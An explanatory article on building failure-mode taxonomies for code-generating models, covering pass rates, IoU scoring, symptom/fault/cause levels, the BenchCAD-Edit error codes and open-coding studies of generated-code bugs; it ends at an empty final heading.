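# How to Build a Failure-Mode Taxonomy for Code-Generating Models

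## What is a failure-mode taxonomy for generated code, and what is it for?

A failure-mode taxonomy for generated code is a set of named, defined kinds of failure, with rules for assigning them to the incorrect programs that a language model writes. Researchers compare code-writing models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic scoring. The usual result is a pass rate, the percentage of tasks for which the model's program was scored as correct. A taxonomy sorts the failures by kind. If a model fails 40 tasks in 100, evaluators might divide those 40 into programs that crash, programs that misuse a library and programs that solve a slightly different problem from the one set.

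Software engineers have long sorted human programmers' bugs in this way, but their schemes need adapting for generated code. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, decided against Orthogonal Defect Classification, an established scheme for human-written software, because it has no separate category for code that fails to compile (cannot be translated into a runnable form). A programmer's editor usually catches such errors straight away, but models working without an editor often make them.

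### How evaluators judge generated code

The basic method is to run the program and see what happens. It may fail to compile, crash partway, run past a limit on time or memory, or finish and give a wrong result. Programs that crash, time out or produce nothing usable are execution failures. Failing output is a wider term for any generated program that does not pass the task's success test, whether or not it runs.

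Most benchmarks run a program on a list of inputs and count it as correct only if every output matches the expected one. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) checked by hand the programs that six models wrote for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, and found 19 incorrect programs that had passed every test. One of them converted numbers to another base but returned an empty string for zero, which was not among the test inputs.

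The opposite error also occurs. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari et al., 2025) describes a task about listing network addresses. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two reserved addresses, as Python programmers conventionally do, and failed. Llama-3.3-70B, which was weaker on the study's other benchmarks, went through every address, as the prompt literally asked, and passed. A failing output has therefore failed a particular test, and whoever wrote the task can be partly to blame.

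When a program builds an object, evaluators can compare the object with a target. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asks models to write programs that construct mechanical parts, and scores the results mainly by intersection over union (IoU), the volume two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together. If the target is a 1,000 mm³ block and the program builds an 800 mm³ block entirely inside it, the IoU is 800 / 1,000 = 0.8. Scores range from 0 for shapes that do not overlap to 1 for identical shapes in the same position.

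IoU can be misleading. Suppose the target is a plate measuring 100 × 100 × 10 mm with a hole 20 mm wide through the middle. A program that leaves out the hole still scores 0.97, although the part is useless to anyone who needs to put a shaft through it. A program that gets every detail right but stands the plate on its edge scores below 0.05. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also rotate the generated shape through 24 orientations and use the best IoU as a diagnostic. A large increase over the original score suggests that the program built the right geometry on the wrong plane.

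Editing tasks bring another difficulty, since a model that changes nothing may already score well. If the instruction was to drill that hole, returning the plate untouched earns 0.97. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much of the remaining gap an edit closes:

(IoU after the edit − IoU before it) / (1 − IoU before it),

with negative results counted as 0. An edit that raises the IoU from 0.97 to 0.985 gets 0.5.

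### Equal scores, different failures

None of these scores shows how a program went wrong, and two systems with the same pass rate can fail in very different ways. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three models on the same 100 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, running each model in six different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies files and tools and sets its limits. Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent and Devstral-Small in mini-SWE-agent each solved 22 tasks and failed 78. In 95% of the Qwen system's failures (about 74 runs), the run stalled, repeated useless actions or exhausted its budget before the repair was complete. The same was true of 50% of the Devstral system's failures (about 39 runs).

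Language models assigned these labels, and the two reviewing models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A gap of 45 points could still remain after correcting a fair amount of mislabelling. The more serious problem is that the harness differs as well as the model. In another harness, OpenHands, loops and exhausted budgets made up only 32% of Qwen's failures. The difference is therefore between two combinations of model and harness, and cannot be attributed to the models alone.

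### Three wrong answers to one task

An invented task illustrates the vocabulary. The model must write `longest_word(text)`, which returns the longest word in a text, the first of them if several tie, or an empty string if there are no words. Here are three wrong answers.

```python
# Reads past the end of the list
def longest_word(text):
    words = text.split()
    best = ""
    for i in range(len(words)):
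        if len(words[i + 1]) > len(best):
            best = words[i + 1]
    return best

# Calls a function that does not exist
def longest_word(text):
    return text.split().max(key=len)

# Runs, but mishandles ties
def longest_word(text):
    best = ""
    for word in text.split():
        if len(word) >= len(best):
            best = word
    return best
```

Each of the three counts as one failure in the pass rate. A taxonomy would give them different error categories, such as "index out of range", "nonexistent function" and "edge case mishandled". An error category is a named, defined kind of failure that a labeller can assign. When a person inspects the program and chooses the category, the result is a hand label.

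A detection cue is a rule that a computer can check and that points to a category. Python stops at the call to `.max` with an `AttributeError`, so a script could search the logs for that word and propose "nonexistent function". The proposal would sometimes be wrong, because the same error appears when a program calls a real method on a variable whose value is `None`. The tie-breaking mistake produces no error message, so it shows up only as a failed test, and only if somebody included a test with a tie. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) presents rule-based cues for the logs of coding agents, and states that they suggest where to look but do not establish why a particular run failed.

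Evaluators may then group error categories into capability layers, each containing the categories they attribute to one ability the task needs. For example, "nonexistent function" might go under knowledge of the language and its libraries, and "edge case mishandled" under following the specification. Unlike the earlier steps, this one relies on inference. Anyone can check that Python lists have no `max` method, but evaluators have to infer from a model's call to it that the model lacks knowledge of Python lists.

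### Symptom, fault and cause

Separating three levels makes the inference easier to examine. The symptom is what an observer sees when the program runs, the fault is what is wrong in the code, and the cause is why the model wrote the faulty code.

| Wrong answer | Symptom | Fault | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads past the end | `IndexError` on any text with a word in it | The loop looks one position too far | A slip in counting; a pattern for comparing neighbours, copied where it does not fit |
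| Calls `.max` | `AttributeError` on every text | Lists have no such method | No knowledge of the correct call; confusion with numerical arrays, which do have one |
| Mishandles ties | Returns "car" for "red car" | `>=` where the task needs `>` | The tie rule overlooked; the rule understood and the comparison written wrongly |

The levels do not correspond one to one. An undeclared variable stops a C++ program from compiling, but in an interpreted language such as Python it typically causes an error only when the program runs, which is partly why Nogueira and colleagues studied only compiled languages. The last column is the hardest to fill. The symptom is in the log and a careful reader can find the fault, but the program text seldom shows the cause. Finding the cause of the tie-breaking mistake would require running the model again, perhaps with the tie rule stated more prominently, to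 see whether the error disappears.

Studies that separate the levels report the same difficulty. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classifies 929 bugs in the software that runs language models, using one taxonomy for symptoms and another for root causes, and reports that root causes were harder to identify. In the *AutoEmpirical* (2025) experiments, language models chose from a ready-made list of root causes. The best model was right for only 49% of bugs, though it had to work from issue reports with little of the code. For generated code, *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 types of mistake in the programs and, separately, six reasons why models make them. The researchers then ran experiments to check that these reasons caused the mistakes, which few other studies do.

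Most taxonomies mix the levels. Nogueira and colleagues' list of runtime errors includes "out of memory", which is a symptom, "uninitialized variable", which is a fault, and "incorrect input processing", which is at least partly a cause because they define it by the model's wrong assumptions about the input. Wang and colleagues use the phrase "root causes" for categories such as "missing condition", although a missing condition is a fault and doesn't explain why the model omitted it. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) stays on one level by using the names of Python's exceptions as its categories. Those labels are easy to reproduce, but they put every wrong result that a test assertion catches under `AssertionError`.

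In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about error analysis in general, that researchers fail to distinguish between individual failures, the categories chosen to describe them, the hidden patterns those categories approximate, and the capabilities or tools that would fix them. A list that mixes levels can still be useful, since labellers often record the deepest level they can see, but its counts need careful interpretation. If a program crashes because the model misunderstood the task, labellers could file it under the crash or the misunderstanding, and a change in that choice would look like a change in the model.

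### What people use a taxonomy for

This matters least when the taxonomy is used to choose a safeguard, because a safeguard can act on a symptom or a fault without anyone knowing the cause. Among 571 C++ compilation errors by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Nogueira and colleagues' classifier attributed 532 (93.2%) to missing imports, meaning that the program used a library without loading it. For GPT-oss:120b, it attributed one in 102 to missing imports. A tool that inserts missing imports would therefore be useful for Gemini 2.0 Flash but nearly useless for GPT-oss:120b.

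The repaired programs might still be incorrect. Even when one small local edit could remove an error, the models in the study produced a fully passing program in only about 12% to 15% of cases after receiving the error message and trying again. Showing that a safeguard works requires a rerun with the safeguard switched on, scored on the whole task.

The categories also have to match what a safeguard can act on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI agent system whose two operators, one human and one AI, first sorted incidents by the job or file that had failed. They dropped that scheme because the same mechanism kept recurring in unrelated places. One example was a copied piece of code that suppressed error messages, and a single scanner for it protected all the places where it appeared. No independent labeller checked their classification, but for this purpose the scanner's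 success matters more than agreement on the labels.

Comparing models requires labels that mean the same thing for every model and enough failures to count, and the tasks and harness should be identical. *CODA-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, sorted 200 failures by hand and compared two models in the same harness. Faulty analysis code was the largest category for GPT-5.5, at 44.0% of its failures, and failure to find the right data was the largest for Kimi-K2.6, at 40.7%. The paper interprets this as a shift in the kind of error as models get stronger. That may be right, but the models differed by only eight or nine points in each category, and with roughly a hundred failures per model, sampling chance could produce gaps of that size.

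Developers also want to know what to train next, and for that the cause of an error matters. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify errors on three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning. The model labelled about 44% of them as mainly something other than reasoning errors, such as miscalculations or missing parts of the answer. A developer who responded to low scores on these benchmarks with more reasoning exercises could be treating the wrong problem. Still, a large category is only a candidate for training. Zhao and colleagues call their own suggestions of this kind priorities, "not verified remedies". To verify one, a developer would have to train on the suspected weakness and check that the category shrinks on new tasks without another growing to replace it.

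The most ambitious use of a taxonomy is to judge what a model cannot yet do, but a failure label alone is weak evidence of that. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 of Zhao and colleagues' 100 tasks in its best harness, but 79 in at least one of the six harnesses. So 16 of its failures in the best harness did not show an inability, whether the success elsewhere came from a better-suited harness or just from another attempt. Failure by every model tested is not enough either. Sharifloo and colleagues found 114 tasks that all six models they tested failed, and on the benchmark that supplied most of those tasks, they traced many failures to vague prompts combined with overly specific tests. A claim of inability would need repeated attempts at clearly worded tasks, and a comparison with tasks that differ only in not requiring the ability in question.

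## What does a complete taxonomy with capability layers look like?

BenchCAD-Edit, the program-editing part of BenchCAD, is a good worked example because Zhang and colleagues describe every stage: the tasks, the score, the error categories, how they grouped those categories into capability layers, and how they assigned labels.

In each editing task, a model receives a program written with CadQuery, a Python library for building solid parts, and an English instruction to make a change, such as widening a hole. The model must return the complete program with the change made. In other BenchCAD tasks, models write a program from pictures of a part, or answer numerical questions about a part from pictures or code. In a post about the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues say editing is of interest because engineers start from an existing program and change a few lines.

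### The editing tasks

The benchmark contains 748 edits to parts from 106 families, such as gears, springs and brackets. For each edit, the researchers started with a program they had already run and whose result an expert had inspected. They changed a parameter or an operation to produce the target part, then checked it the same way. They then wrote the instruction from a template, and a second author reviewed it for ambiguity.

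As a last check, Zhang and colleagues ran two strong models on the edits and investigated unexpected failures. They revised or dropped an edit if models consistently disagreed about what its instruction meant. This offers some protection against the vague prompts that Sharifloo and colleagues found behind many apparent failures. It could also have removed some clear but difficult instructions. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many edits they changed or dropped.

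They sort the edits into five types by the smallest change to the program that would be correct.

| Type | Edits | Smallest correct change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, literal replacement | 180 | Replace one number that the instruction states | Increase a cylinder's radius from 4.5 to 5.85 |
| T2, chained transformation | 104 | Add one line that rotates, mirrors or repeats the whole part | Rotate the part by 90 degrees about the X axis |
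| T3, relative computation | 111 | Replace one number with a value calculated from another | Make the central hole's diameter twice the hub's height |
| T4, feature edit | 199 | Insert or delete one block of three to seven lines | Drill a hole of diameter 6 along the Z axis |
| T5, geometry rebuild | 154 | Rewrite several blocks | Replace ramped arms and a raised centre with one flat cross |

A short invented program shows how the types differ. It makes a round hub with a hole through the middle.

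```python
result = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .cylinder(6, 15)           # hub: height 6, radius 15
    .faces(">Z").workplane()   # go to the top face
    .hole(8)                   # central hole: diameter 8
)
```

For a T1 edit to the hub's radius, the model only has to find the 15 and replace it with the number in the instruction. The T3 example in the table also changes a single number, but the model must work out which number is the hub's height, double it, and change the 8 to 12. The model also has to account for the fact that `cylinder` takes a radius and `hole` takes a diameter.

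A T2 edit keeps all these lines and adds one at the end, such as `result = result.rotate((0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), 90)`. The two points in brackets define the axis of rotation, so the model has to put them in the right order. T4 edits add or remove a single feature, such as a hole, a slot or a chamfer (a bevelled edge). T5 edits involve trigonometry, or several features that have to change together.

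The prompt also requires models to make the smallest change that carries out the instruction. They must not rename variables, reorder operations or alter any feature the instruction does not mention.

### The score and the results

The benchmark's main measure, accuracy, is the share of the remaining IoU gap that a model closes, averaged over all 748 edits. Because negative results count as 0, a model that damages the part scores the same as one that returns it unchanged. The IoU between original and target is below 0.99 in every edit, so there is always a measurable gap to close.

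Suppose that the T1 example concerns a plain cylinder 20 mm tall. The original cylinder fits inside the target, so their IoU is the ratio of their volumes, 4.5² / 5.85² = 0.5917. If the model writes 5.6 where the instruction said 5.85, the IoU with the target rises to 5.6² / 5.85² = 0.9164. The edit then scores

(0.9164 − 0.5917) / (1 − 0.5917) = 0.795.

The model has ignored an explicit number and still earns about four fifths of the credit.

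Accuracy can also be much lower than the plain IoU. In the earlier example of the plate that needs a 20 mm hole through its centre, if the model drills the hole 2 mm off-centre, the IoU with the target is 0.992, but the edit closes only 74% of the gap.

Accuracy is an average of such fractions, not a pass rate. A model could reach 0.8 by getting four in five edits exactly right and failing the rest completely, or by getting every edit slightly wrong.

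Zhang and colleagues list ten results for seven models. GPT-5.3 with thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, came first with 0.865, and GPT-oss 120B came last with 0.561. All three models listed both with and without thinking scored higher with it. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.811 to 0.853, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.795 to 0.837. GPT-5.3 gained the most, since it scored only 0.740 without thinking and came sixth. The other three scores were 0.708 for o3, 0.615 for GPT-4o and 0.608 for Nemotron-3 120B. The paper gives no margins of error, so the 0.012 gap between the top two may mean little.

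Zhang and colleagues report that models have nearly solved edits that replace a single number but still struggle with rebuilds that affect several blocks.

They also argue that editing is harder for models than writing a program from pictures, which their tables do not establish. Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking scored 0.811 on editing and had an average IoU of 0.274 when it worked from pictures. The editing score measures progress from an existing part, while IoU measures how closely a part built from nothing matches the target, so the two scores do not show which task is harder.

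In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much the editing score depends on the written instruction. For 100 of the edits, they replaced the instruction with pictures of the target part, and the scores of four OpenAI models fell to between 0.04 and 0.34. A picture can show a new hole but not that a radius should be 5.85, and the models scored close to zero on edits that change a dimension. Adding pictures of the original part to the written instruction made little difference for three of the models and raised o3's score by about seven points.

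### Eight codes in four layers

Zhang and colleagues sort every output that runs but fails into one of eight error categories, coded F01 to F08. Each category belongs to one of four capability layers.

| Code | Meaning | Example | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F01, wrong value | The operation is right but a number is wrong | Radius of 5.6 where the instruction says 5.85 | L1, visual understanding |
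| F02, wrong instance | The model edits the wrong one of several similar features, or disturbs a neighbour | Enlarges the front hole when the instruction names the rear one | L1 |
| F03, wrong placement | Operation and value are right, but the position or orientation is slightly off | Hole 2 mm off-centre | L1 |
| F04, wrong axis or direction | The part rotates, mirrors or extends the wrong way | GPT-4o swaps the two points that define a rotation axis | L2, CAD operations |
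| F05, wrong selector | The code picks the wrong faces or edges | Chamfer on all the top edges when only the outer rim needs one | L2 |
| F06, almost no change | The edited part is practically the same as the original | The model deletes the wrong line, or edits only a comment | L2 |
| F07, incomplete update | The model changes some of several matching features | Scales two legs out of four | L3, parametric abstraction |
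| F08, compositional mismatch | A complex shape is partly right, but its structure does not match the target | Bevel with the correct angle along the wrong strip of the part | L4, spatial reasoning and code synthesis |

In F04, swapping the two points that define a CadQuery rotation axis reverses the axis, so a part that should turn by 90 degrees turns by −90 degrees. The selector in F05 is a short expression that picks out part of a solid. For example, `.faces(">Z")` selects the face furthest along the Z axis, which is the top only if the part stands upright in that direction. If the generated code uses the wrong direction, it puts the feature on the wrong side but still runs.

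The codes describe different levels of a failure. F01 (a wrong number) and F05 (a wrong selector) are faults in the program. F06 (an unchanged part) is a symptom that very different faults can produce, including a complete failure to attempt the edit. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 without thinking returned the original program, byte for byte, in 49% of its failed edits. None of the eight codes identifies why the model made the error. The layers add a claim about the cause by attributing the codes to abilities.

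The layers come from a hierarchy of abilities that BenchCAD uses throughout. L1, the lowest, is recognising a part and its details. L2 is knowing the operations that build it. L3 is expressing a design through the right parameters and the relations between them, as engineering standards often require. L4 is combining all of these in a working program with a consistent spatial plan.

The paper illustrates the first three with programs that models wrote from pictures. For L1, GPT-5.3 built the body of a hexagonal bolt but left out the thread and the chamfer on top. For L2, the model was shown a twisted bracket, but its program contained no twisting operation and produced two brackets at right angles to each other.

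The L3 example is a coil spring that follows the German standard DIN 2095. Its end coils sit closer together and have flat outer surfaces so that the spring can stand on them. The model correctly chose to sweep a cross-section along a helix, but it spaced all the coils evenly and got the cross-section wrong.

The clearest example for L4 comes from the editing tasks. Three models had to cut a hole through a motor cap, but they cut it before adding the raised section on top, which sealed the hole.

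In the editing tasks, the same layers contain rather different failures. L1 contains wrong numbers and misplaced features, although the model sees no pictures when it edits from a written instruction. L3 contains only incomplete updates, and an example such as scaling two of four legs has little to do with industrial standards. L1 and L2 have three codes each, and L3 and L4 have one each.

### How the labels came about

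The eight codes do not cover execution failures or outputs that count as "ok" because they meet the benchmark's strict standard. Zhang and colleagues show execution failures as a separate segment in their chart of each model's outcomes, but leave them out of the charts that divide failures among the four layers.

This separation avoids guessing at an ability from a crash, but it also classifies similar mistakes differently. When a model misuses an operation, the failure can count towards L2 if CadQuery builds the wrong shape, but it counts towards no layer if CadQuery raises an error. A model could therefore appear to have fewer L2 failures because more of its mistakes stop the program.

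The researchers have a finer list of execution failures. It separates programs that Python or CadQuery cannot interpret, programs that raise an error while running, programs that take longer than 30 seconds, and programs that produce a solid with near-zero or inverted volume. But they used this list to screen their own reference programs, and they report the models' execution failures as a single category.

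For the other failures, a label combines an automatic detection cue with an audit by the authors. The cues draw on whether the program ran, how closely the part it produced matches the original and the target, and checks of the part's structure. The authors then inspected the model's code and the rendered part. They applied the same rules and the same map from codes to layers to all ten runs. Rules that changed from one model to the next could create a difference between the models.

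Fixed rules do not make the labels correct, and the paper leaves out much of what a reader would need to check them. Its biggest omission is a measure of agreement between labellers. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how many authors took part in the audit, whether two people labelled any output independently, whether labellers knew which model had written the output, or how often the audit overturned the label that the cue suggested. Without that last figure, readers can't tell whether the labels come mostly from the automatic rules or depend heavily on the authors' judgement.

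The description of the procedure is ambiguous. In the main account, Zhang and colleagues describe automatic cues followed by an audit, but in the caption to the list of codes they describe the failures as hand-labelled. These may be two descriptions of the same process, but they could also mean rather different amounts of human work. Ten runs of 748 edits produced 7,480 outputs, and assigning a category to every failure among them takes much longer than approving suggested categories.

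The paper also gives no numerical threshold for the strict standard that separates "ok" from failure. The threshold must be demanding, since F01 and F03 cover parts that closely match the target, but its exact value determines how many small errors count as failures. Nor does the paper say which code takes precedence when a failure fits several. Its example of F08, a bevel along the wrong strip, could also be coded as a wrong selector or a wrong placement.

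The score has a similar gap. The prompt demands a minimal edit, but the edit leaderboard reports neither of the two checks the paper describes, which test whether the part changed outside the area of the requested edit and compare the structure of the two programs. A model could therefore rewrite half the program and still get full marks for accuracy if the resulting part was right, even though an engineer would have to review every altered line.

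### Later versions and current scores

The BenchCAD project's GitHub page lists version 1.0 as released and frozen. Version 2.0 is in preparation, with a new collection of parts and an evaluation in which models can use tools, get the results of running their code, and revise it over several turns. The project also plans a harder version with private test items, to reduce the risk that the answers were in models' training data. The roadmap does not include a revision of the failure codes or a study of labeller agreement.

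Newer scores for BenchCAD come from system cards, the documents in which AI developers report tests of a model when they release it. The scores are average IoU on the image-to-code task, where a model sees four views of a part and writes a program to build it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives scores for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives that model's score.

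| Model | IoU without tools | IoU with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.277 | 0.521 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.378 | 0.678 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 |

Anthropic averaged each score over five runs on a random sample of 1,000 of the 17,900 parts, and has found that scores on such samples are within 0.01 of those on the full set. With tools, the model could crop the images to see details, and it had a computing environment containing the images and standard software libraries, so it could build a part, compare it with the images and correct the program before submitting it. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to this kind of visual checking.

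The tools even changed the order of the models, moving Claude Opus 5 from slightly behind Claude Mythos 5 to far ahead of it. In Zhang and colleagues' table from May, Gemini 3.1 Pro with thinking scored 0.279, the highest of the general-purpose models whose programs usually ran. A small model that they had trained on BenchCAD itself scored 0.752, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 now both exceed that with tools.

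Comparisons with results from May need some care, because Anthropic corrected two faults in the benchmark. The original prompt mixed up the four camera positions. The original grader also rejected correct geometry if a program returned it as a raw shape, without the wrapper object CadQuery programs usually return. Anthropic noticed that this turned some outputs of models such as GPT-5.5 into errors. A taxonomy would have recorded those outputs as execution failures, although the fault was in the grader. The BenchCAD repository now includes both corrections.

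Neither system card gives a score for BenchCAD-Edit or sorts the remaining failures by code. The published distribution of F-codes therefore describes only the models that Zhang and colleagues tested in May, without tools. A model that can render its own part might make fewer F06 or F05 errors, because the render could show that nothing has changed or that a hole is on the wrong side. Testing this would require running the editing tasks with tools and labelling the new failures by the same rules.

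## Where do the error categories come from?

"Wrong axis or direction" is a useful category for failed CAD edits but not for failures in a payroll program, so research teams tend to build their own lists from failures they have collected. They usually use open coding, a method also used to analyse interviews and survey answers. A code here is a label that a reader attaches to a piece of data, not program code.

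### Open coding step by step

1. The team draws a random sample of failing outputs from every model and type of task it wants to cover.
2. Two or more people read each output separately and describe what is wrong in their own words, with no list to choose from.
3. They compare their descriptions and put similar ones together.
4. They name each group and write a definition, with examples and rules for borderline cases. This is the first version of the codebook.
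5. They use the codebook to label a new batch separately, then discuss their disagreements. If a failure fits no category, they add one. If a definition changes, they relabel the earlier outputs it affects.
6. They stop revising when new batches fit the existing categories, and label the remaining outputs.

For failed CAD edits, the second and third steps might produce something like this (the notes are invented):

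| Labeller's note | Group |
|---|---|
| Lengthens two of the four legs | Some matching features left unchanged |
| Widens the front pair of holes, but the instruction says all four | Some matching features left unchanged |
| Hole is 12 mm wide and should be 6 mm | Wrong number |
| Rounds every edge instead of the top ones | Wrong edges selected |

The first two notes concern different features and different operations, but both edits change only some of the items in a set that should change together. The labellers could instead have grouped the failures by feature, with one category for legs and another for holes. Those categories would be easier to apply, but they would split one kind of mistake across several headings.

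### Fixing the categories in advance

The alternative is to choose the categories before reading any failures. They can come from a theory of the abilities involved, like BenchCAD's four layers, or from the stages of the task. For example, to edit a program, a model has to interpret the instruction, find the relevant lines, decide on a change and write valid code, which gives four categories.

Starting from an existing list is quick, and every study that adopts the list can compare its counts with the others. It also lets evaluators include a rare but serious failure, such as deleting a user's files, that may not turn up in their sample. But labellers have to fit whatever they find into the list. This is particularly hard when the categories are stages at which errors arise, because a hole in the wrong place could come from a misread instruction or a badly chosen line, and the finished program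 may look the same in both cases.

Many teams adapt an existing list of error categories. Nogueira and colleagues started from a taxonomy made for LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles. They removed labels that only made sense on that site, and dropped "syntax error" because it overlapped with more specific categories. They also added "missing imports", without which Gemini 2.0 Flash's most common C++ compilation error would have had no proper category.

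### The early studies

In *An Empirical Study of Code Generation Errors made by Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) applied open coding to failures on HumanEval. They collected 161 errors from five models. More than half of the errors came from InCoder-1.3B, a small model that solved only 12% of the tasks. Four authors compared each program with a correct solution and identified how the two differed, where the error was, and what its root cause was. After three rounds of refinement, they had 14 "semantic" types, which describe what is wrong, and 14 "syntactic" types, which describe where in the code the error is.

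They then compared three of the models. All three failed the same 25 tasks, but they made the same semantic error on only one of them. One task where their errors differed asked for the product of the last digits of two numbers. CodeGen-16B multiplied the whole numbers ("missing multiple statements"), and InCoder wrote loops that had little to do with the task ("wrong logical direction"). ChatGPT came close with `abs(a % 10 * b % 10)`, but Python evaluates that expression from left to right, so for 148 and 412 it gives 6 instead of 8 × 2 = 16. Song and colleagues labelled this "incorrect arithmetic operation".

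*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) used functions from real open-source projects instead of short exercises. Three models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, had each written ten programs for each of 230 Python functions. After some filtering, 1,997 faulty programs remained, and the researchers sampled 333 of them. Two researchers separately labelled every program in the sample, and a third settled disagreements.

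The pilot batch of 33 programs produced eight categories. The next two batches of 50 added one each, and the last four batches added none. The final ten were these:

| Pattern | Meaning | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The program does something other than what the prompt asks | 21% |
| Missing corner case | It works except on some unusual inputs | 15% |
| Silly mistake | It contains something pointless, such as identical code in both branches of an `if` | 10% |
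| Hallucinated object | It uses a function or object that nobody has defined | 10% |
| Incomplete generation | It is empty or stops partway | 10% |
| Wrong attribute | It uses an attribute that the object does not have | 9% |
| Non-prompted consideration | It adds an unrequested step that causes an error, such as sorting the result | 8% |
| Prompt-biased code | It works only for the example in the prompt | 7% |
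| Syntax error | Python cannot parse it | 6% |
| Wrong input type | It calls the right function with the wrong type of data | 6% |

To test the list outside the benchmark, Tambon and colleagues emailed 382 developers and researchers and posted on two Reddit forums. They showed respondents the ten patterns with examples and asked how often each one came up and how hard it was to diagnose and fix. The 34 people who replied had encountered all ten, in roughly the same proportions as in the sample. This supports the categories on the list but is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because respondents could suggest other patterns only in an optional comment field. The group was also small and probably unrepresentative.

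Later researchers still use these patterns as a reference point. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) reports that `AttributeError`, `TypeError` and `AssertionError` made up 84% of failures on a benchmark of whole Python classes, and links these errors to Tambon and colleagues' patterns of hallucination and missing context. The link is loose because many different mistakes can cause an `AssertionError`.

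Wang and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2023 study, extended the work on HumanEval to six models and 557 incorrect solutions. They also changed how they looked for errors. If a program took a different approach from the reference solution, they debugged the program itself instead of comparing the two line by line, which would have marked harmless differences as mistakes.

They began with 160 of the solutions and a codebook of 7 semantic and 8 syntactic types. Four authors then tried the codebook on three batches of ten. It grew to 11 semantic and 13 syntactic types after the first batch and to 13 and 14 after the second. The third batch added no new types.

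Labeling each error by both its location and what was wrong proved useful. Errors occurred in similar places across models, with over 40% in whole blocks of code that were missing or wrong, but the mistakes themselves varied a great deal. Errors in the same place can also need very different repairs. An incorrect function argument might be a wrong constant, a faulty calculation or the wrong variable. In a task about sentences beginning with the word "I", for example, both ChatGPT and GPT-4 checked for the letter without a space after it, so "It rained" would count. Song and colleagues classified ChatGPT's error by location, as "incorrect function arguments", while Wang and colleagues classified GPT-4's by what needed fixing, as a "constant value error".

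### Categories that fade and return

Any list of error categories depends on which models produced the failures. In Wang and colleagues' study, the two smallest models, InCoder and SantaCoder, produced 283 of the 557 incorrect solutions, and GPT-4 produced 18. For each of the four weaker models, between 7% and 25% of the failures were meaningless code, such as a function containing only `pass`. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced none.

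That is good evidence of a real decline. The two stronger models had a combined 60 failures. If 7% of their failures were still of this kind, the chance of seeing none in 60 would be about 1%. Wang and colleagues also found only 9 of their 13 semantic types in GPT-4's failures, but this is much weaker evidence because they had only 18 failures to examine. A type that makes up 10% of GPT-4's failures would have a 15% chance of not appearing in a sample that small.

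Tambon and colleagues saw a similar shift between models. Syntax errors made up 9% of the labels for CodeGen and 3% for Codex, the strongest of their three models. The share for missing corner cases rose from 6% to 24%. Codex's code was more often nearly right, which makes its mistakes harder to spot.

An error category that has almost vanished can come back. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compares a model with two further-trained versions of it, each of which wrote 53,888 Python programs. The original had 216 outputs that Python could not parse, for many different reasons. In each of the trained versions, over half of all outputs contained a closing bracket with no matching opening one, as in `range(1, len(numbers)))`. Evaluators who had deleted "syntax error" from their list as a problem from 2022 would have had to put it back, so it makes sense to keep such categories even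 when they are empty.

### Tasks and real projects

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Tambon and colleagues left out functions that depend on other code in the same project, because the prompts did not give enough information to write them. This was fair to the models, but their list could not include misuse of a project's own code. A HumanEval answer is a single short function that has no user interface and calls no outside service. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, covers agents such as Cursor and Replit, and its categories include mismatched user interfaces, faulty connections to external services, and repeated code.

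Literature reviews inherit these limits. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) combines the findings of 72 studies into one taxonomy. This gives it wide coverage, but it will still lack any kind of failure that none of the 72 studies could detect.

*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) instead draws its categories from developers' own records, supplemented by interviews. A search of GitHub found 914 commits (saved changes to a project) that seemed from their messages to fix problems in AI-generated code, and a manual check removed the false positives. The study also used 299 conversations between developers and AI tools that contain code and signs of a mistake by the model. In interviews, 20 practitioners and researchers helped check and extend the list of issues. The resulting taxonomy, published in November 2026, has 87 types of issue.

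Many of these go beyond functional bugs. A benchmark that only runs tests cannot detect code that works but is unpleasant to maintain. A developer who maintains that code may well complain about it, so field data can add categories that pass-or-fail tests cannot.

It is much less useful for estimating how common those categories are. An issue enters the data only if somebody noticed it, blamed it on AI and said so in writing, so the data omits problems that nobody found or that developers fixed without comment. It also lacks a count of the AI-generated code that caused no trouble, so nobody can calculate failure rates for the 87 types. Evaluators could sensibly use the types as candidate categories to look for in a controlled set of tasks.

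### How many failures are enough?

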